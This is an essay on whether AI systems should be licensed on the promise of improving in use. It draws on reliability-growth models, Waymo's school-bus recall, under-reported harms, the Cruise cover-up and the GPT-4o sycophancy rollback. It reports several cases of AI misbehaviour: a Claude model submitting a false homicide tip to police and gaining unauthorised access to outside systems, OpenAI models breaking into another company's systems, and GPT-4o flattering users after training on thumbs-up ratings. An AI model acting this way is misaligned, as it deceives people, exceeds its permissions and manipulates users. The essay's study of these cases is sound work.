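
In practice, that value comes from expert judgement or from earlier projects. For a new AI system there may be no comparable project, and the experts who know it best usually work for the developer.

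The National Research Council panel describes a method that gives a system "additional credit" for its latest corrections before anyone has tested them. This is a limited form of improvement credit because it covers only changes that engineers have already made. The panel warns that when a system falls well short of its target, uncertainty about how well the fixes work limits the credibility of the result, and it suggests further testing. The estimates are also too optimistic if they ignore failure types that have not yet appeared.

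### The American defence record

American defence programmes have long depended on reliability growth, often starting with unreliable designs and using extensive testing to bring them up to the required level. Between 2006 and 2011, the Pentagon's testing office reported to Congress on 52 major systems. Half missed their reliability thresholds, according to the National Research Council, but all 52 went into full production.

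Those figures do not directly measure how good the forecasts were, because a system can also miss its threshold when its designers do poor work or its testers run out of money. But the panel generally traced the shortfalls to the earliest stages of testing, and found that programmes that later failed had often recorded far too many failures in their first tests. Commercial manufacturers had mostly succeeded by making the initial design reliable, whereas starting with low reliability and improving it had mostly failed. A regulator who gives credit for later improvement makes the less successful strategy more attractive.

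The panel accepted using growth models to plan tests and, if their assumptions hold, to track a system's current reliability. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models' predictions fail "past the very near future".

How long a system has been tested is often a poor guide to its reliability, because conditions change. Suppose engineers test a system in the cold, repair every fault they find, and then test it in the heat. It may fail more often, even though it now has fewer faults. A driving system may likewise fail more often after moving from Phoenix to a snowy city, and a forecast for its first years on the market would have to account for many such moves.

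### Forecasting Waymo's disengagements

An AI system in regular use produces far more data than a prototype missile, so growth models might work better for it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried eight growth models on Waymo's test driving in California. The data covered 51 months and 528 disengagements, which are failures that cause the car to hand control to a human driver. After each disengagement, they used the models to predict how many miles the cars would drive before the next one.

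Most of the models were biased. The Goel–Okumoto model, for example, was too optimistic, while two others were too pessimistic. The researchers then recalibrated the models by measuring how far each one's past predictions missed and adjusting its later ones to compensate. If the cars kept failing sooner than a model predicted, recalibration would make its next predicted failure earlier.

Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models, although it made the best-calibrated one slightly worse. After recalibration, four of the five models shown in detail gave similar estimates of the median distance to the next disengagement, at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The Goel–Okumoto model remained an optimistic outlier.

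The models succeeded, but the test was narrow. They had hundreds of failures to work with and had to predict only the next one, not the failure rate several years later. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage, and repeated this to see whether the random placement affected the results.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues warn that using them as one could be dangerous, because developers might work on reducing disengagements instead of making the car safer.

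Koopman's point that a software update can make past data less useful applies even to a growth model whose predictions have all been accurate. The latest update may have made failures far more common, but the forecast will not change until the next failure. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues conclude that growth models cannot establish that a safety-critical system meets a very low limit on serious failures. For rare events, they propose a separate method, conservative Bayesian inference.

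The rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to notice that an update has made it more common. A disengagement might occur within a few thousand miles. But if an update doubled a car's fatality rate from 1 to 2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would drive 50 million miles, on average, before the first death under the new software. At Waymo's 2026 rate of 4 million miles a week, that would take about 12 weeks, and the company might have changed the software again by then. A single death also would not show that the rate had doubled.

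### Corrections that cause new failures

The model that removes failure types one at a time assumes that correcting one type doesn't affect the others. This is often a fair approximation for conventional software, where a programmer can change a few lines without affecting the rest. But retraining a machine-learning system to correct one error changes parameters that it also uses for other tasks, so it may begin to fail at something it used to do well, which engineers call a regression.

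Even occasional regressions can stop improvement. Suppose each correction cuts a failure type's rate by 80%, but one correction in ten introduces a new type that causes 2 failures per 1,000 hours. The average correction then adds 0.2 failures per 1,000 hours. Correcting a type that causes 5 failures per 1,000 hours removes 4, so the added failures hardly matter. But correcting a type that causes 0.25 removes only 0.2, so on average the total failure rate doesn't fall.

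Developers tend to find the common types of failure first, so a system whose updates cause regressions improves quickly and then stalls, and the stall is hard to predict from early data. Developers may be able to avoid it by testing each update against old failures, which catches some regressions before release. But a forecast that leaves out regressions will be too optimistic.

Some regressions reach the public. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it had made the chatbot too flattering. In a well-documented driving case, a fault led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

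Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo, the behaviour had not appeared before this release, so a growth curve fitted to the company's record up to August could not have predicted it.

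### Whether Waymo's school-bus correction worked

Waymo responded quickly. Its monitoring picked up the first known incident on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and it installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. There were no collisions. In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the correction was sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although Texas authorities had asked it to.

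The school district in Austin, Texas, is a good place to check because all its buses carry cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

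Violations fell from about 1.5 a week to less than 0.4, a drop of roughly three quarters. The correction probably helped, but school holidays explain part of the drop, and nobody has published how far Waymo's cars drove near the district's buses in either period.

The district disagreed, complaining that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that its updates were in place. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, mentions that the district's letter listed 19 incidents. That matches the total on 14 November, so the five apparently happened before every car had the new software and are weak evidence against the correction.

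The later violations are harder to dismiss because they followed a test session with the district. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of testing, and two or three more violations occurred afterward. Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet differs from a human driver in that every car repeats the same error until the company changes the software.

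One of the later cases shows why fix effectiveness is hard to quantify. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's software queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

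Waymo's correction may have worked perfectly in that case, since the car stopped and moved again only because a person gave it bad information. Fix effectiveness could be close to 1 if the failure type is defined as "the car thinks it is blocking the bus", but it is clearly lower if the type is "the car passes a stopped school bus". Developers have a reason to prefer the narrow definition, although the choice doesn't change the danger to children getting on the bus.

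In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

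The agency's statement and the Austin figures could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The fault was widespread for about two months before the correction, and about nine months of school followed it. If the agency's count covers that whole period, more than 80% of incidents would have occurred after the correction even if it had no effect. The monthly rate fell by nearly three quarters if the true share after the correction is 55%, but doubled if it is 90%. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer. The correction did not end the violations, although the company had been confident enough to keep its cars running near schools.

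Two other Waymo recalls give some reason to doubt that improvement is steady. NHTSA warned in one that cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and in the other that they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo had no complete fix ready for either problem, so it first restricted driving in bad weather and on freeways.

Such restrictions protect people immediately, but they distort a growth curve. The failure rate falls because the cars avoid difficult conditions, and it may rise again when the company lifts the restriction. To measure improvement, a regulator would have to compare failure rates under similar conditions, for example by calculating separate rates for freeways and city streets.

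### Growth curves as planning tools

Growth models are still useful for planning. Before development begins, somebody has to decide how much testing to pay for, and a curve based on similar systems is better than a guess. The National Research Council panel considered this use reasonable as long as the assumed rate of growth was plausible.

In one of its examples, planners use such a curve cautiously. The system must average 65 hours between serious failures. The planners aim for 90 hours by the end of development testing because they expect a drop of about 10%, to 81 hours, under realistic conditions. The margin between 81 and 65 hours makes the system likely to pass even if its test results are somewhat unlucky. With improvement credit, the regulator does the reverse and assumes that a system that falls short in testing will do better in the field.

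*Summary of Findings and Recommendations From the National Research Council Report*, by Fries, Cherry and colleagues, supports using reliability growth during development to prepare a defence system for a separate operational test. The system must then demonstrate its reliability in that test, regardless of its growth curve. A licensing authority could similarly let a developer use a growth curve to decide when to apply, but judge the application on the system's measured performance.

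Growth curves also help regulators spot a programme that is going wrong. If the developer of the system that failed 40 times in its first 1,000 hours promised improvement with a β of 0.6, we would expect about 37 failures over the next 2,000 hours. With a β of 0.8, which means slower improvement, we would expect about 56. A regulator who treated 47 or more failures as a sign of the slower curve would be wrong less than 10% of the time, whichever curve was correct. The warning would come after 3,000 hours in total, long before the 8,900 hours at which the developer promised to meet the target.

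The panel made an exception to its general caution when a system is far below its targets, since growth methods can show that such a system has little chance of reaching them without a major redesign. A pessimistic forecast deserves more trust than an optimistic one because undiscovered failure types and future regressions would usually make the outcome worse.

A regulator could therefore require a developer to submit a growth curve before a limited trial, along with the number of failures at which the trial must stop. This works only for types of failure that happen often enough to be tracked during the trial. If one failure in a hundred injures someone, the two curves in the example differ by only 0.2 expected injuries over those 2,000 hours, so the regulator would have to rely on less serious failures as a warning.

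## Harms that field data miss

Reliability growth models start from a count of failures, which was treated as complete in the examples so far. In ordinary use, nobody sees every harm. The recorded number of harms is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that was reported, so a regulator who sees only the recorded number cannot tell whether harms or reporting changed.

Suppose a system causes 100 harms every year. If people report half of the first year's harms and a quarter of the second year's, recorded harms fall from 50 to 25. The system then appears to be improving faster than the 46% a year needed to pass the four-year test in the earlier worked example, even though it still causes 100 harms a year.

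| True harms, year 1 and year 2 | Share reported | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 50%, then 25% | 50, then 25 |
| 100, then 50 | 50%, then 50% | 50, then 25 |
| 100, then 60 | 30%, then 60% | 30, then 36 |

The first two rows show identical records. In the third row, the developer has cut harm by 40% but also made reporting easier, so its record gets worse, and a regulator who rewarded falling counts would penalise it.

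### Harm that nobody reports

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that doctors and patients may report but do not have to.

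*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matches 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. The other devices account for the remaining 349, so more than half of the 823 must have had none.

A device without reports may be harmless, or its failures may have gone unnoticed. Babic and colleagues point out that the two products with the most reports may simply have conscientious manufacturers. They also describe a remote heart-rate monitoring platform that had only two reports, both of an emergency alert that failed to reach the right people. The same failure could kill someone the next time.

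None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32% do not give its date, so nobody can place the undated failures on a growth curve. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) drew on 8,617 reports about devices that remove blood clots. Without the number of procedures, it could only rank complications by how often they appeared in the reports and could not work out a patient's risk. Manufacturers also differ in how readily they report.

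*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) therefore treats the database's counts as lower bounds. The counts can show that a device is dangerous, but harm can rise even while they fall.

Even products that report their own failures, such as connected cars, leave gaps in the data. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment, so a company relying on such data would miss most crashes.

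### Harm put down to the user

Many of the 231 malfunction reports about the glucose monitor attribute the problem to the user, such as one who inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. In a 2019 case, a heart test called HeartFlow gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software was not at fault.

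Babic and colleagues accept these explanations and see the HeartFlow case as over-reporting, which makes sense if the question is whether the software has a fault. But a regulator deciding whether to keep a product on the market should care about the combined performance of the software and its users, because patients depend on it. If users keep inserting expired cartridges, for example, the manufacturer could design a meter that rejects them.

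In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for such a permissive system, rather than setting the crashes aside as driver error.

### Errors that depend on what the system decided

The HeartFlow error was discovered because the patient's pain led to another scan. A patient with the same wrong result but no symptoms would probably have counted as a success. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which people's true outcomes are observed.

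Bail is the standard example. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied more than half a million defendants in New York City. Judges had released about 74% of them, and the researchers could check whether those people came back to court, but not what the others would have done if released. So if an algorithm's recommendation sends a harmless person to jail, the data will not show the mistake.

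In medical screening, the hidden errors are usually missed cases. Suppose an AI tool screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a disease, and doctors run a confirmatory test only on the patients it flags. An update then raises the tool's threshold for flagging a patient.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 450 | 350 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 950 | 300 |
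| Missed patients | 50 | 150 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 32% | 54% |

The number of missed patients triples, but the developer sees false alarms fall by more than two thirds. Even if one missed patient in ten returns with symptoms and a doctor traces the error, the total number of known errors falls from 955 to 315.

Doctors could expose the problem by also testing a random sample of the patients the tool clears. Among 1,000 such patients, they would expect to find about 6 missed cases before the update and 16 after it. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial substitute. Some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reach them more or less by chance, so the defendants lenient judges release provide some evidence about those strict judges jail.

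### The wrong measure of success

A record can be complete and still measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs, which its developer used as a proxy for their need for care.

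At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm used spending to estimate need, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

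The algorithm predicted costs well, and about equally accurately for both groups. More field data of the same kind would have improved its cost predictions without making it fairer. If its outputs also affected who received care, later cost data would partly reflect those outputs, creating a feedback loop.

The researchers found the bias because they had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients and, working with the researchers, found that predicting both health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. In this case, deployment led to a correction only after outsiders had chosen a different measure.

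### Late and thinly spread harm

Some harms are hard to notice because they resemble things that happen anyway. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people in which 46 patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo. The difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment. Graham, Campen and colleagues estimated in The Lancet (2005) that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the increase, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis.

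An AI system's mistakes can also be hard to detect from individual cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single result proves a malfunction, because even if the estimates were accurate, about one patient in five would not have the disease. The error is visible only across the group, but the FDA's system collects reports about individual events.

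*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes a real failure of this type. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays.

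Suppose a system has 10 million users, and 1% of them, or 100,000, would develop a certain illness each year without it. If the system raises that risk to 1.02%, it causes 2,000 extra illnesses a year. But if the number of cases usually varies by 3%, or 3,000, from year to year, the increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

A randomised comparison could still find them. With about 3.9 million people in each group, one using the system and the other not, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few drug trials could be that large, but a software company with 10 million users could test an update this way by giving it to half of them first. The company would still have to wait for slow harms to appear, and might want to release its next update before then.

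### When the developer holds the records

In the Cruise crash mentioned earlier, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The dragging mattered most for judging the software, because without it the crash looked mainly like the human driver's fault.

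Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for officials in several meetings, but that internet problems had probably prevented some of them from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging to the officials, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

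The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The fines were tiny compared with that investment, so the threat of losing its permits gave Cruise a much stronger reason to be candid.

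A developer may also hold records that it has not examined. During a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, was performing practice tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It submitted a false tip, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade several kinds of action, such as making purchases, but not submitting forms.

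The website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, more than two months later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

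Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents, and says they had minimal real-world impact. But the delay is informative because conditions for detection were unusually good, since the company was running its own test and had a transcript of what the model did. The police had only the tip, with no sign that an AI had written it, so they could not have reported the problem.

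Even a search of complete transcripts can miss serious incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own tests in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

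Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it covers only one type of harm, and the reviewing model came from the same family as the models it reviewed.

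### Safety claims from incomplete records

An accurate count of every failure can still omit details that a safety claim depends on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) considers a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a self-driving car should carry out its next manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Some records give only the combined total of both kinds of failure.

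Not knowing the type of failure can make a large difference after a monitor's first failure, though it makes none before then. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that it meets its limit, and then fails once. An assessor who takes account of the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed would accept roughly a thousandth as many. If the assessor cannot assume that even a good monitor occasionally makes each type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

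A monitor good enough to pass might almost never make one of the two types of error, needless interventions or missed dangers. If an assessor cannot rule that out, seeing that error even once is strong evidence that this monitor is not good enough. A record that combines the two types hides this evidence. Salako and Muhammad therefore calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. After two failures, for example, the assessor would consider two needless interventions, two missed dangers, and one of each.

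Unreported harms weaken safety claims based on field data. If people report every harm, three million uses without a recorded harm support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 1 per million uses. If people report only half of all harms, the same record supports only a rate below 2 per million.

### Tests before release also miss harms

Supporters of early release can fairly reply that pre-release tests also miss problems. Waymo, for example, found its school-bus fault only through monitoring after release. Keeping a system off the market would not reveal rare or slow harms either.

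Field data are more useful for finding faults than for crediting a system with improved safety. One clear report can reveal a fault, even if people fail to report many similar cases. Showing that harm has fallen is harder, because the regulator must know that people are still reporting about the same share of it. Pre-release tests have some advantages here, since engineers know how many trials they ran and can deliberately include hazards to check whether the system handles them. A licence can require developers to recreate some of these advantages in the field.

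| Why the harm is missing | Most useful remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports it | Mandatory reporting of harms and amount of use | People cannot report what they do not notice |
| The report blames the user | Near-miss data and independent investigation | Someone must still decide which misuse is foreseeable |
| The system's decision hides the outcome | Checks on a random sample of cleared cases | Some decisions are too dangerous to randomise |
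| The measure is a poor stand-in | Independent access to underlying records | Outsiders may choose a poor measure too |
| The harm is late or thinly spread | A long randomised comparison | The software may change before the result arrives |
| The developer controls the data | Independent access to raw logs | Outsiders need time and skill to search them |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a system for reporting adverse events a critical first step towards judging regulation by evidence. It can only be a first step because a legal duty to report doesn't ensure that companies report fully, as Cruise's conduct showed when it was required to report its crash.

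Regulators can estimate how much a reporting system misses by comparing it with a second source. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) describes using machine learning to find complications from hip implants in doctors' notes, without relying on filed reports. Suppose a manufacturer reports 30 harms, a search of medical notes finds 40, and 12 appear in both. The search found 12 of the manufacturer's 30 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all cases, the true total is about 100, and the manufacturer reported 30% of them. The true total is probably higher than this estimate, because severe cases are more likely to appear in both sources.

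Near-misses, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, are more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning. They also show patterns of misuse before anyone is hurt and disputes over blame begin. But a near-miss is a proxy for harm, so a licence that depends on reducing near-misses carries the same danger that Zhao and colleagues saw in disengagements.

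## How early harms become hard to undo

A harm can persist after it is discovered. A developer can misread its field data and make the system worse. Users and institutions can rely on a system so heavily that they resist the correction. Some releases cannot be recalled, and some injuries are permanent.

### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was meant to improve the model's personality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

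The trouble began in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them using several measures called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone told that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and discover the mistake a year later.

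Before the update's release, automated tests of the model's behaviour found no problems, and a small trial with real users went well. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's researchers had discussed flattery as a risk, but no test in the release process measured it. The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

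The user trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same evidence that had pushed the model towards flattery in training. A larger trial would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. If people approve of 70% of ordinary answers and 72% of flattering ones, a thousand ratings of each would leave it unclear which they prefer, but a million of each would make it clear. The health-cost algorithm had the same weakness, since more data made it better at predicting the wrong thing.

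After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. Late on the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What made the quick rollback possible

Supporters of early release can fairly count this as a success. Within days, real use exposed a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed, and the company reversed the update within a week. It then added tests for flattery and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, which is part of its case for releasing models in stages.

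The speed depended on conditions that many systems lack. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could change the model for everyone at once, and it still had the previous version. The fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where large numbers of people could notice it. The new version had been out for only a few days, too short a time for users to build their work or private lives around it.

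Rare harm would have been much harder to notice among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old software also did not help anyone who had already acted on the bad advice.

The episode supports careful trials more than general release. Some testers had sensed the problem before the release, and OpenAI has since planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly. Volunteers who described their conversations might have identified the flattery without exposing everyone else to it.

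### Feedback loops in predictive policing

OpenAI noticed its mistake because it looked at more than the ratings. Mistakes are harder to correct when a system's outputs determine what its developer can observe. If police send patrols wherever software predicts crime, they will find crime mostly in those places, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. This is the selective labels problem, and retraining the software on those records can make an early error grow.

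*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of the process. One officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

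When both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours eventually settles at a random proportion. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely, so the police could end up sending nine in ten patrols to district A only because of early luck.

In the model, if two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B, but in the model B's share approaches 100%.

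That result describes the very long run. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the number of black balls would have to grow about 2,000-fold before the officer visited B twice as often as A. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck matter more than the small difference in crime. The imbalance can grow faster in systems that discard old records, because each new record then counts for more.

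Ensign and colleagues included such forgetting when they simulated patrols in districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of local drug use. One district began with 609 incidents on record and another with only 7, although estimated drug use was 36% lower in the second. If patrols had been proportional to drug use, 61% would have gone to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all of them there.

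Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first district's share settles at about 66%, which is much closer to the correct 61%. But this assumes residents of both districts report crime in proportion to how much occurs.

The researchers also propose a correction in which the police discard some records of crimes that officers discover and give the software only the rest. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes they find in A and 10% of those in B. Both areas then supply records at 0.09 times their crime rates (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the extra patrols no longer inflate A's record. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio,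 without any change to the program itself.

The correction works only if police know how often they patrolled each district. It also cannot help if officers record offences more readily in one district than another, because the remaining records have the same bias. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that technical changes to the model alone cannot prevent discrimination, because biased policing produces extra arrests that enter the data for retraining.

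A regulator who expects an AI system to improve through use should require evidence from a source the system does not influence, and a log of the decisions that determined what people could observe. This is harder for chatbots because, while a police department can count its patrols, OpenAI has no comparable figure for how much flattery raised a user's rating.

### When users resist a withdrawal

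Three months after the rollback, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from 381 accounts taking part in the protest, so they don't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

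In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would try again to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that newer models now offered what they had asked for. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but 0.1% of 500 million people is half a million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were making their own replacements. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February, although software developers could still use an older version of the model.

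Dependence therefore delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. In April, the same company had reversed an update to the same model, on the same servers, within a few days. The cases differ in other ways, since users were complaining about new behaviour in April and about losing the old behaviour in August. Still, the comparison suggests that withdrawing a system becomes much harder once people have had more than a year to get used to it.

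The delay also matters for safety. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The users most attached to the old model probably had the most to gain from that improvement, and they had the strongest reason to oppose the change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead people to resist its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

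Some users had reasonable objections when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some had spent months fitting GPT-4o into their work, some found GPT-5 less creative, and others objected mainly to losing a choice they were paying for. Reasonable objections also make a system harder to withdraw, so a regulator's threat to end a licence is most credible early, before many people depend on the system.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

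Several American states now claim that OpenAI encouraged this trust and then abused it. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws.

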